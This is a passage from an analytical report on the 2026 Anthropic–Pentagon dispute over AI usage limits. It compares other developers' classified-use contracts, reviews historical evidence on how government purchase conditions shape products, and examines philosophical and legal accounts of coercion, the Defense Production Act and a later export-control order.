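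OpenAI claims that its agreement has more guardrails than Anthropic's did. The claim has some merit, because Anthropic's limits were only written terms. But those terms prohibited two uses whether or not they were legal, while OpenAI's protection depends partly on how government lawyers read the law. OpenAI also told the government that it opposed the designation and asked officials to offer every developer the same terms.

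### What Google, xAI and others accepted

Google amended its contract on April 27 to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The company has not published the contract, but Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* describes reported wording. Under that wording, the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. The wording also requires Google to help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

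A Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to the consensus against these uses, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the contract's wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". He seems to be right on the reported terms, because "should not" is weaker than "shall not" and Google gave up control of the filters that might have enforced the limit.

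Google did limit its military work in another way, by withdrawing in February from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones. It officially cited a lack of resources, but internal records showed that the withdrawal followed an ethics review. A developer can accept broad terms for its general model and still refuse to build a particular weapon. That refusal gives it no control over how the military uses the general model, which is why more than 600 employees had urged Google to reject the classified deal.

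Less is known about xAI. *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (Axios, 2026) reports that a defence official confirmed xAI had agreed to "all lawful use" on classified systems, but neither xAI nor the Pentagon has published any limits.

On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which now owns xAI), Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle and Reflection, a startup that makes open models. The Pentagon said it would deploy their technology for "lawful operational use", DW reported. Two months later, Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails".

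| Developer | Permitted use | Domestic surveillance | Autonomous weapons | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (its offer) | All lawful uses except two | Prohibits mass surveillance of Americans | Prohibits lethal use without human oversight | Claude Gov's monitor cannot block requests |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans | Prohibits independent direction where existing rules require human control | OpenAI runs and updates them |
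| Google (as reported) | Any lawful government purpose | "Should not" wording | "Should not" wording, without appropriate human oversight | Google changes them at the government's request |
| xAI | All lawful uses | No published limit | No published limit | No published terms |
| Five other companies | Lawful operational use | No published limit | No published limit | No published terms |

### What the pressure achieved

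In mid-February, Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems. By May, the Pentagon had agreements with eight other companies. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that avoiding dependence on a single vendor was a priority. The threats against Anthropic may have done little to bring about these agreements. xAI agreed before Hegseth made the threats, and Google signed a month after a court had blocked the presidential ban and one of the designations. The companies also had a commercial reason to accept, because a rival had left a market they wanted to enter.

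Anthropic kept both limits despite the threats. It had offered to drop most of its other restrictions during the negotiations, but the talks collapsed before that offer became a contract. The Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use" and lost a supplier that had been willing to give it nearly everything it asked for. It then applied that principle rather loosely to OpenAI.

Most of the known changes were to contract terms. Google's promise to adjust its filters could also change how Gemini behaves for military users, though neither side has disclosed whether the government has requested any adjustments. OpenAI says it will not provide models without safety training or with their "guardrails off". Nobody has reported that a developer changed its post-training to satisfy the demand.

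### Federal agencies and Mythos

The president's ban lasted only a few weeks in practice. Anthropic announced its Mythos model on April 7, after briefing senior officials at several agencies, and offered national security customers free help securing critical software. Mythos was valuable to the government because it could find security flaws in software. According to news reports cited in the California case, OMB began preparing procedures for agencies to use it. The Pentagon was still using Anthropic's models at the end of April.

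By June, agencies wanted to use Mythos but had no clear guidance from the White House (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*). Officials who considered the tool important risked offending the president by using it. Later that month, parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so one part of the department had been relying on a supplier that the department's leaders were describing in court as a security risk.

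The administration remained divided in the autumn. In early September, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026). Three weeks later, the D.C. Circuit panel upheld the Pentagon's right to exclude Claude. In October, GSA nonetheless signed its new discount agreement with Anthropic for civilian agencies.

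## Evidence that purchase conditions change products

Nobody has shown that the federal AI rules changed a model, but governments have used purchase conditions to influence other products for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results. A few of these conditions changed what sellers offered to all their customers, while others may have produced little more than paperwork. The best evidence on AI comes from China, where facial-recognition firms wrote more software for private customers after police contracts gave them access to large amounts of surveillance video.

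### Airbags in government cars

American carmakers opposed federal rules that would have required airbags for much of the 1970s and 1980s. For the 1985 model year, GSA, which buys cars as well as software for agencies, ordered 5,000 Ford Tempo sedans with a driver's airbag. Ford was the only company that bid. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) paid the extra cost, which GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984) put at about $1,050 per car, or a little over $5 million for the whole order.

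The order had a larger purpose than protecting federal drivers. Elizabeth Dole, the transportation secretary, hoped it would encourage manufacturers to sell airbags to anyone who wanted one and persuade private companies to buy them for their fleets, according to *Remarks Prepared for Delivery by Secretary of Transportation Elizabeth Hanford Dole* (1985).

Ford soon offered the driver's airbag as an option on the Tempo and the similar Mercury Topaz, according to Driver's *Saving Face* (1986). For the 1990 model year, it planned to put airbags in about a million cars, half of its passenger fleet and 200 times the original federal order. The Christian Science Monitor's *Air Bag Numbers Balloon As Rules Tighten* reports that Chrysler planned to put them in every car it made in America.

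The government's order was not the only reason airbags spread, because a federal safety rule required some form of automatic protection in every new car from the same model year. Carmakers could have met the rule with seat belts that fastened themselves. In *Safety Sells*, Albaum (2005) argues that airbags prevailed because customers believed they were safer. Albaum had worked for an insurer that campaigned for airbags, but Chrysler's decision to go well beyond the rule fits this explanation.

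The federal order for Ford Tempos with airbags probably helped most by giving Ford a reason to start production and NHTSA a fleet to study. By March 1989, these cars had driven an estimated 250 million miles, according to *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles Through March 31, 1989* (Roberts, 1989). The Tempos and 539 police cars that NHTSA had fitted with airbags had been in 167 crashes in which the airbag inflated, and none of the drivers had severe or critical injuries. Two airbags went off in parked cars, which led to design changes. GAO had warned that the project was too small to give statistically significant results on deaths and injuries, but expected it to show whether carmakers could produce airbags and whether fleet drivers would accept them.

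### Green building rules in California

In the 2000s, some California cities required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED, a certification that a non-profit gives to buildings with enough environmentally friendly features. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) examined whether private developers adopted the standard too, although the rules did not apply to them.

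The researchers compared 26 cities that had such a rule with 180 that did not. They matched the cities on population and on the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a rough measure of how much residents cared about the environment. Cities with a rule gained about 2.1 more private LEED registrations a year than similar cities without one. That is a large difference, since the average city in the comparison had 7.4 private registrations in total by 2008. Neighbouring cities without a rule also gained 0.15 registrations a year.

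The evidence is weaker when the same cities are compared before and after they adopted a rule. Private registrations still rose faster afterwards, but the change was not statistically significant, except in the larger sample of neighbouring cities. With only 26 cities, this test could easily miss a real effect. But the comparison between cities could also reflect a difference that the matching did not remove.

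Simcoe and Toffel think the rules solved a coordination problem. Architects and builders had little reason to learn the LEED standard until developers wanted LEED buildings, and developers hesitated until they could find people who knew the standard. A city that had to build to the standard gave the architects their first customers. Consistent with this, more professionals passed the LEED exam in cities with a rule. The effect was no stronger in cities where residents cared more about the environment, so the rules probably did more than make people aware of LEED.

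The researchers warn against applying their result to markets where the government buys little. Governments account for about a quarter of US spending on maintenance and repair construction, whereas the Pentagon agreement could provide less than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue. Building developers also had their own reason to adopt LEED, because certified buildings rent for 3 to 5 percent more.

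### Hiring by federal contractors

Some purchase conditions concern a seller's conduct instead of its product. Executive Order 11246, which President Johnson signed in 1965 and President Trump revoked in 2025, required larger federal contractors to make good-faith efforts to employ minorities in proportion to their share of the qualified local workforce. It covered all of a contractor's workplaces, including those that did no work for the government.

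Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, used employment records from 1978 to 2004 to follow workplaces as their companies became government contractors and, in many cases, later stopped being contractors. Five years after a workplace first came under the affirmative action rule, the black share of its employees had risen by an average of 0.8 percentage points. For comparison, a rise of 0.8 to 1.3 points across the whole US workforce would have closed the gap in joblessness between black and white Americans.

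More surprisingly, the black share of a company's workforce rose by another 0.8 percentage points in the five years after it was last a contractor, although the rule no longer applied. Miller suggests that companies had invested in better ways of judging applicants, such as job tests and links with schools, and kept using them because they worked. It seems less likely that they were hoping for another contract, because the gains lasted no better at former contractors that later won one than at those that didn't.

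A later study, *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* (2022), used a similar method on data from 2000 to 2014 but found no change in hiring or employment shares for any minority group. Even random audits made no difference, which suggests weak enforcement. A revised version of the paper describes a gap between complying with the law as written and making meaningful changes.

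The rule mainly required a written plan for each workplace, and the enforcement agency reviewed only about 1 percent of workplaces in 2004. A company could therefore write the plan and keep hiring as before. The federal neutrality rule for AI has the same weakness, because sellers can meet much of it by handing over documents.

### Facial recognition in China

A firm that trains a facial-recognition model needs many images of the same faces from different angles. Chinese police collect such images through large networks of street cameras, and a firm that wins a police contract can work with the footage. One contract in Heilongjiang province was for a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

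Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, studied whether this access led firms to make more products for private customers, such as software that tracks shoppers in a store. They matched government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with the programs that facial-recognition firms had registered with a Chinese ministry, and used a neural network to sort the programs by intended customer.

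Comparing firms that had police contracts with firms that did not would have been misleading. The winners were older and already wrote more software, and a contract brings money and political connections as well as data. The researchers therefore compared firms that had all won police contracts. They called a contract data-rich if the police force was in an area with more cameras per person than the median, and data-scarce if it was in an area with fewer. They estimated the effect of government data by subtraction:

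effect of data = growth in output after a data-rich contract − growth in output after a data-scarce contract.

The calculation measures each firm's growth against its own earlier output, which removes any fixed difference between firms. It also removes industry-wide trends. The table shows the number of additional programs three years after a firm's first police contract.

| Intended customer | After a data-scarce contract | After a data-rich contract | Difference |
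|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | 5.8 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| Government | 5.6 | 8.5 | 2.9 |

The difference of 1.9 commercial programs equals 20 percent of what firms had produced before the contract, and the difference of 2.9 government programs equals 52 percent. Both kinds of output grew, even though government work could have drawn engineers away from commercial products. Only the last column estimates the effect of data, because the other two include the contract's other benefits and any growth the firms would have had without the contract.

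The main threat to this result is that data-rich contracts might differ from the others in ways besides data. For example, police forces with many cameras may be in richer places or may choose firms that are about to grow. But the two groups of firms had similar trends in output before their contracts, and the result held when the researchers excluded Beijing and Shanghai, left out contracts from a firm's home province, or adjusted for contract size and local income.

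The measurements are somewhat uncertain. The number of cameras is only a stand-in for the data a firm received, and the neural network identified the intended customer correctly in about 72 percent of test cases. The number of programs is also a weak measure of their quality, although the results were much the same for major releases alone.

Beraja and colleagues then tried to separate the effect of having the data from the effect of learning to handle it. Firms with data-rich contracts also wrote more software for storing and managing data, so they had probably learned something they could use elsewhere. But when the researchers adjusted for how much of this software each firm had written before its contract, the estimated effect of data-rich contracts on commercial products barely changed. They conclude that firms reused the data, or models trained on it, in commercial products. This is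 plausible, though a firm's past output is a rough guide to how much it could learn from a new contract.

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2021) found that Chinese AI firms with government contracts to help suppress unrest innovated more for both government and commercial markets.

These studies show that government work can change a firm's commercial products without a clause requiring it, when the firm can reuse what it gains from the contract. Because the contracts had no such clause, the studies do not test a procurement condition like the American ones. A US developer could likewise reuse an agency's feedback or its examples of specialised work, unless the contract forbids it. The effect might be smaller for language models, which learn mainly from text that developers can get elsewhere, whereas Chinese facial-recognition firms had few private substitutes for police video.

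### Conditions set by other governments

Other governments also attach conditions to AI purchases, sometimes with aims that conflict with the US administration's. The European Commission supports voluntary model clauses that public bodies can copy into their contracts. A supplier that signs them promises to manage risks, document the system, allow human oversight and check its training data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Since 2024, California has asked companies bidding for state contracts to disclose any generative AI in their products. Governor Newsom's 2023 order, which led to this requirement, also called for guidance on how such tools could affect vulnerable communities.

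A developer can check its data for discrimination and still build a model that answers accurately, so these conditions do not always contradict the federal neutrality rule. But the federal order treats concepts such as systemic racism as ideological, so a change that a European city welcomes could look suspicious to a federal official. If the demands diverge further, developers will have more reason to handle political questions through system prompts, which they can vary by customer, instead of changing the model that all customers share.

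No published study seems to have examined whether the European clauses or California's disclosure rule changed an AI product. The closest is a study by Kuehnert and colleagues that scored vendors' disclosure forms rather than their products.

Local governments may also be too small to insist on much. Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Lines*, interviewed 17 people who work on public-sector AI in the UK. One said that councils were "at the mercy of vendors to an extent", because suppliers might not act on their feedback in good time. Several councils' digital leads also complained that suppliers were slow to respond to requests for new features. The sample is small, and the researchers found many participants through their own networks. But the complaint is consistent with the size of the companies involved. Microsoft alone has won more than £1 billion in UK public contracts since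 2018. Councils could gain some bargaining power by agreeing on the same clauses and buying together.

In poorer countries, organisations that fund AI systems could set conditions in place of the buyer. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) reports that no major funder of important AI systems in the Global South requires an independent evaluation as a condition of funding. The paper found fewer than 20 published audits and assessments across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and much of Asia in ten years, although researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone.

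Galdon Clavell and Magaard write on behalf of an organisation that conducts such audits, so it would benefit from the requirement they recommend. Its experience still shows why the wording of a condition matters. It completed audits of a child-welfare system and a job-matching system in Latin America, but neither report was ever released. A funder that wants the public to benefit from an evaluation should also require its publication.

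### When a condition reaches other customers

Purchase conditions can also fail completely. In 1993, the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let the government decode them, with legal authorisation, using keys held by two federal agencies. Officials hoped federal orders would help make the chip a common standard. Few private buyers wanted encryption the government could decode, and the administration abandoned the idea within a few years.

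| Condition | Cost of extending it to others | How the government could check | Other customers' view | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbags | About $1,050 per car at first | Inspecting and testing the car | Came to want them | Spread widely, helped by a safety rule |
| Green buildings | Extra design, materials and certification | Outside certification | Paid higher rents | More private LEED buildings |
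| Minority hiring | New recruitment methods | Reviewing a few workplaces | Had little reason to notice | Gains in 1978–2004 data, none in 2000–2014 data |
| Clipper chip | A chip in each telephone | Inspecting the telephone | Did not want it | Failed |

These few cases can't prove a general rule, especially since researchers may prefer to study policies that seem to have worked. But they suggest that a condition spreads most easily when the seller can extend it cheaply to all its customers, the government can check it, and other customers want it or don't mind it. Airbags were expensive at first, so customer demand can partly make up for a high cost.

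Language models meet the cost requirement better than cars or buildings do. Once a developer has changed its shared model, giving the new version to another million customers costs almost nothing extra, and is often cheaper than maintaining a separate government version.

Compliance with a neutrality clause is much harder to check than compliance with a security standard. In 2007, OMB told agencies to use a standard set of security settings on their Windows computers and to make software suppliers certify that their products worked with it. A program can compare a computer's settings with such a list in minutes. No equivalent list exists for an ideologically neutral model, and the developers' own bias tests ranked the same models differently. Without a test that both sides accept, developers could complete the paperwork for a neutrality clause but change little in practice, as happened in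 the later years of the hiring rule.

Whether other customers want what the government requires depends on the condition. Most want accurate answers, but they disagree about politics, and some would leave if a model seemed to favour the administration. Many would be alarmed by a model that helps with military targeting.

Government tests might have wider influence than government spending. LEED was still new when California's cities adopted it, and their decision gave architects a reason to learn that standard rather than another. Methods for testing language models are also unsettled. If GSA published a good test of accuracy or bias, private buyers might start asking for the scores, and developers would then have a reason beyond federal contracts to improve them.

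How long a change lasts may depend on what the developer had to build. Miller's contractors seem to have kept their new hiring methods because they had already paid for them and found them useful. A developer that builds good bias tests for a federal contract would probably keep using them after the contract ended, but one that complied by adding a paragraph to a system prompt could delete it the day the contract ended.

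## When a buyer's condition becomes compulsion

Nearly everyone who has argued about the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon agrees that the government may refuse to buy an AI model. They disagree about the stronger steps it took or threatened, and about whether a customer that can also regulate and prosecute its supplier is only a customer. Philosophers usually decide whether something is compulsion by asking whether someone who refuses ends up worse off than they would otherwise have been. Several of the government's steps could count as compulsion or not, depending on what "otherwise" means. Forbidding military contractors to deal with Anthropic and ordering the company to supply Claude are compulsion on any reasonable comparison, though that alone does not make them wrong.

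### The buyer, the state and the scarce supplier

The market-choice view holds that the government, like any customer, may decide what it wants to buy, and a seller who dislikes the terms can sell to someone else. On this view, officials should not have to spend taxpayers' money on a product they consider unsuitable. Eastman (2026) writes in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a ‘Supply Chain Risk’* that the Pentagon "need not rely on an AI supplier" whose restrictions might interfere with essential operations. Joel Thayer adds a democratic argument in a statement for AFPI, that the terms of war should be "defined by those most accountable to the American people" and not by companies seeking profit.

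Opponents of the government accept much of this. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), a free-market group that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, concedes that the state "has no obligation to bankroll any particular business model". It objects that the government "blacklisted and boycotted the company" instead of just ending a contract.

On the compulsion view, companies have more reason to fear the state than other customers because it also regulates, prosecutes and licenses them, and they can lose private business if they displease it. *Just Security* describes a "Chokepoint State", in which the executive controls access to things companies need so as to "reward allies, punish enemies, and set rules" (*AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*). Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, called the supply chain risk designation "the destruction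 of a company for its political and philosophical orientation". *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026) points out that Ball is hard to dismiss as a partisan critic. Some libertarians agreed with the compulsion view. *Pentagon to Anthropic* (Brown, 2026), written before the bans, said the feud gave "a frightening picture of the government's agenda" on AI.

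Supporters of the compulsion view need to show that officials used or threatened to use another power to obtain a contract term. The government always has these other powers, so if merely having them were enough, every government purchase would be compulsion and no agency could bargain. In February 2026 supporters could point to such a threat, because Hegseth told Anthropic what would happen if it did not accept "any lawful use".

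Some of the government's supporters say Anthropic was the one putting pressure on the state. Thayer argues that a supplier able to "withhold, alter, or condition access to critical technology" creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. Claude was then the only frontier model on the military's classified systems, so the Pentagon had to accept Anthropic's limits or go without a frontier model there for some time.

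But Claude did not stay irreplaceable for long. By mid-June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*). In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the rest of the classified work would soon follow. The worry was reasonable in February, because a commander in the middle of an operation could not have waited that long, but it is a better argument for having several suppliers than for punishing one.

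### Threats, offers and baselines

Each side accuses the other of coercion, and the American legal scholar Robert Hale would have said that both were right. Hale (1923), in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*, starts with a customer who pays five cents for a bag of peanuts because the law forbids eating them without the owner's consent. Similarly, workers accept jobs because the law bars them from food they have not paid for, and employers raise wages because workers might leave. Hale concludes that people's incomes depend on how much pressure they can put on one another.

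On this account, the Pentagon coerced Anthropic by threatening to withhold money, and Anthropic coerced the Pentagon by withholding permission. Hale did not use the word as a criticism, writing that "to call an act coercive is not by any means to condemn it". He warned against circular reasoning, in which people call a form of pressure coercion because they dislike it, then condemn it because it is coercion.

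The usual objection is that Hale's definition covers too much. Zwolinski (2026), in *Are Markets Coercive?*, observes that under it, someone who refuses to donate a kidney coerces the dying patient. Hale could accept this and add that the refusal is justified. But then calling an act coercive doesn't show whether the pressure is acceptable, which is the question in the argument about Anthropic.

*Coercion*, by Kiener, explains a narrower distinction that the philosopher Robert Nozick drew in 1969 between threats and offers. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they refuse, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they agree. Both definitions need a baseline for judging who is worse or better off. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day promises not to if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer if the baseline is what normally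 happens, but a threat if the baseline is what morality requires, because the owner should not be beating or owning anyone.

Anthropic's case has at least three possible baselines. Suppose the company earns $14 billion a year from other customers and $100 million from the Pentagon. If the baseline is no contract, Anthropic expects $14 billion. It still earns that if the Pentagon stops buying, so the warning "accept our terms or we will buy elsewhere" is not a threat. If the baseline is the existing contract, Anthropic expects $14.1 billion, and the same warning is a threat to take away $100 million. If the Pentagon also imposes a penalty that costs Anthropic $2 billion in private sales, the company is left with $12 billion, which is below both of these baselines.

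The same demand can therefore be an offer in one setting and a threat in another. When officials told Anthropic that it could join GenAI.mil, a new platform, only if it dropped its restrictions, they were offering extra business on their own terms. When they demanded those terms for work already under contract, they were threatening business Anthropic already had. Hale gives a similar example of a man who demands another thousand dollars to do what he has already promised, which most people would call a threat. However, the Pentagon had committed very little money and could let the agreement lapse, so Anthropic had no right to expect the business to continue indefinitely.

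The claim that Anthropic coerced the state is also hard to support if the baseline is the existing contract, because the Pentagon had agreed to both limits and Anthropic was asking for nothing new. If the baseline is no contract, a restricted model is an offer that the Pentagon can decline. To show that Anthropic was making a threat, the government's supporters need a baseline on which the state is already entitled to every lawful use of a private company's product, a principle few of them would accept for other goods.

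The third baseline is equal treatment, or whether Anthropic fared worse than a rival that wanted the same thing. Lee and colleagues think it did: "The Pentagon accepted those terms from OpenAI. It blacklisted Anthropic for demanding them." But OpenAI's limits on weapons follow existing rules and Anthropic's did not, so the two companies' positions were not quite the same. That difference could explain why the Pentagon bought from OpenAI and not Anthropic, but it hardly explains why the Pentagon called Anthropic a security danger.

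Nozick's rule was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. Anthropic would prefer the existing contract, but by that rule every supplier that loses a favourable deal could claim it was threatened. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer instead asked what the person is entitled to. On his theory, a proposal is coercive only if it is wrongful and the person is morally entitled to give in to it. A person is not entitled to give in, for example, if a stranger threatens to trample their flowers unless they commit murder. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer accepted that different questions call for different baselines. For instance, the baseline would be the contract in a dispute over unpaid money, and equal treatment in a complaint about political punishment.

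Under the second half of Wertheimer's theory, if Anthropic's leaders believed that Claude would kill the wrong people in an autonomous weapon, fear of losing sales might not have entitled them to agree. A company in that position could not escape blame by pointing to the government's pressure. Anthropic refused, so nobody coerced it on the common view that coercion has to succeed. Other philosophers count a serious attempt as coercion even when it fails.

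Kathleen Sullivan, a constitutional scholar, doubts that the search for a baseline can succeed. In *Unconstitutional Conditions and the Distribution of Liberty* (1989), she argues that because the state rarely has to provide a benefit, there is no expected course of events to compare with: "In a world without baselines, coercion cannot be tracked." She proposes asking instead how a condition shifts power between the state and its citizens, and whether it treats people with different views evenly. The size of the shift depends partly on how far the government has replaced private alternatives. By that measure, conditions set by a small customer should worry people less than those set by a government that buys most of what a company makes.

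Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, proposes a more practical test. A threat to do something lawful is coercive only if it is contrived, meaning the act would not have happened if no threat had been possible. The Pentagon might well have replaced Claude anyway, because it wanted a model without usage limits, so announcing this in advance was a fair warning. The designation looks contrived because Hegseth said he would impose it only if Anthropic refused, which makes little sense if he thought the company was dangerous regardless of what it signed.

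### From declining to buy to ordering supply

The table applies the three baselines to six acts, from mildest to most severe, for a company in Anthropic's position. Each cell shows whether the act leaves the company worse off than that baseline.

| Government's act | No contract | Existing contract | Equal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to buy | No | Only if it could count on renewal | If a rival gets a deal on the same terms |
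| Buys only on stated terms | No | If the terms change midway | If rivals get easier terms |
| Cancels a contract | No | Yes | If a rival with the same terms keeps its contract |
| Bars all agencies from buying | Not in government sales | Yes | Yes |
| Forbids contractors any dealings with the company | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Orders supply by law | Yes | Yes | Yes, if rivals sell by choice |

Supporters of both views usually accept the first two acts, but even these can be improper. Sullivan imagines a Democratic government that offers a tax benefit to Republicans who change party. The offer leaves nobody worse off, yet it uses public money to weaken the opposition. Real purchasing rules can have a similar fault. Some American states require contractors to certify that they do not boycott Israel, and Cuffman concludes that many such laws probably violate the First Amendment's protection of free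 speech.

A strict market-choice view would allow both examples, since anyone can decline. To exclude them, its supporters need to add that a condition must concern what the government is buying. "Any lawful use" meets that requirement because it covers what the Pentagon may do with Claude. The neutrality rule is a harder case because, although it also concerns the product, the product is text and the rule applies to its politics.

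If the existing contract is the baseline, cancelling it is always a loss for the developer. But proponents of the compulsion view cannot treat every such loss as wrongful, because an agency has to be able to stop using a product it no longer trusts. Ball and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation both accept this.

The foundation objects once the government bars every agency from using a company's products. That objection is persuasive in Anthropic's case, since the two limits did not affect most agencies' work. But a ban on all agencies can be sensible. In 2017, the US government told civilian agencies to remove antivirus software made by the Russian company Kaspersky, fearing that Russia could exploit it. That danger would have been much the same in any agency. A better test is whether the reason for a ban applies across the government or concerns only one buyer.

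Ball draws the line later, at trying to destroy the company. He accepts that the government could insist on removing Claude from its own supply chain. Hegseth's announcement that military contractors could have no commercial activity with Anthropic crossed that line, although the formal letter that followed was much narrower. Thayer's argument does not justify the announcement either. Keeping Claude out of a contractor's targeting software may protect a military operation, but the announcement also covered uses such as payroll, where a ban would not.

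The contractor ban could also have made the Pentagon's own offer coercive. As Kiener explains, the philosopher David Zimmerman argued that an offer can coerce when the person making it blocks better alternatives, as when an employer offers a badly paid job and stops the worker from looking elsewhere. A government that offers a company a contract while cutting it off from other customers is doing the same thing.

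The best counterexample to Ball's line is a law about Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Since 2020, the law has barred US agencies from contracting with companies that use certain Huawei equipment, even if they use it only in work unrelated to the government. Many people who objected to Hegseth's announcement would accept this law. Unlike the announcement, it targets particular equipment instead of all business with a company, and it came from Congress. Huberfeld and Lawrence (2026) argue that courts should distinguish conditions that Congress has authorized from those that officials impose through other executive powers.

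Thayer's democratic argument is weaker for the same reason. Hegseth answers to an elected president, but he set the "any lawful use" rule in a memo, without a vote in Congress. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks Congress should make the rules for military AI, rather than the Pentagon or Anthropic. If Congress had made those rules, a supplier's refusal to follow them would have been harder to justify.

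Ordering a company to supply its product is plainly compulsion, but people often accept it in an emergency. During the coronavirus pandemic, both the Trump and Biden administrations used such powers to direct medical supplies, vaccines and tests to domestic needs. This supports Hale's point that the government can be right to compel someone. But the government then needs a better reason than an ordinary buyer does, because the company cannot refuse.

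### The Defense Production Act

The government's main power to order supply comes from the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. Officials threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026 but never did.

*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes two kinds of power in Title I of the Act. The president can require a company to fill a defence order before its other orders, which the government does regularly. The president can also make a company accept and perform a contract, or allocate goods and services "upon such conditions" as national defence requires. Companies that disobey face criminal penalties. The government used these broader powers to ration metals during the Korean War but has rarely used the allocation power since. The original Act also let the government requisition property, but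 Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The Pentagon could therefore try to order Anthropic to provide Claude, but it could not use the Act to seize the model.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must also find, among other things, that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Officials could have argued in February that Claude was scarce, but that would have been difficult by the summer, when most of the Pentagon's AI work had moved to competitors.

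Lawyers disagree about what an order could demand. The milder possibility was that the Pentagon would ask for the same Claude without the usage policy's two restrictions. The government could argue that this was an existing product on new terms. Anthropic could reply that the limits were part of the service and that it had never sold Claude to anyone without them. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thinks neither argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein gives the government a slight advantage because the wording on conditions is so broad.

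Forcing Anthropic to retrain the model would be much harder to justify, because a retrained model looks like a new product. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have argued that the government can make companies accept orders for things they don't normally make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest appeals court, replies that Congress should have said so clearly if it meant to give the government that power. The Commerce Department's regulation also lets a company reject an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", unless the department directs otherwise.

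The government also has a textual argument, since the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology, and retraining Claude might qualify. Officials could add that Anthropic already makes versions of its models without the usual training against harmful answers, for its own safety research. But Anthropic does not supply those versions to customers, so the regulation still seems to favour the company. Courts have also become sceptical of officials who claim sweeping powers under unclear laws.

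The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge refused in one of those cases, finding that the government wanted authority Congress had chosen not to give. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a law that fills gaps in court procedure. The Pentagon would have a stronger legal basis, because the Defense Production Act was written to compel companies. Anthropic could still argue that training is a form of expression and that the government cannot make it build a model with values it rejects. Courts have not settled that question.

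Even a lawful order might produce a poor model, because the work would depend on engineers who objected to it, and the Pentagon would have trouble checking the result. Officials may never have wanted to issue one. Baker notes that "the availability of potential authority" is sometimes enough to get a result without using the law. Legal uncertainty itself makes refusing riskier for a company, since it would probably have to obey the order while asking a court to suspend it.

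Most of the Act's powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026. A House committee had voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend them for five years but limit the power to prioritise orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. In late October, President Trump was still planning to use the Act to increase fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have turned it into a general tool for intervening in the economy. That history makes its use against an AI company easier to imagine, though experts told the Associated Press that this would be unprecedented (*What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*).

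### The June 2026 export-control order

The government can also affect a supplier through powers unrelated to buying. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. The order covered foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department threatened civil and criminal penalties in its letter to the company, Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users.

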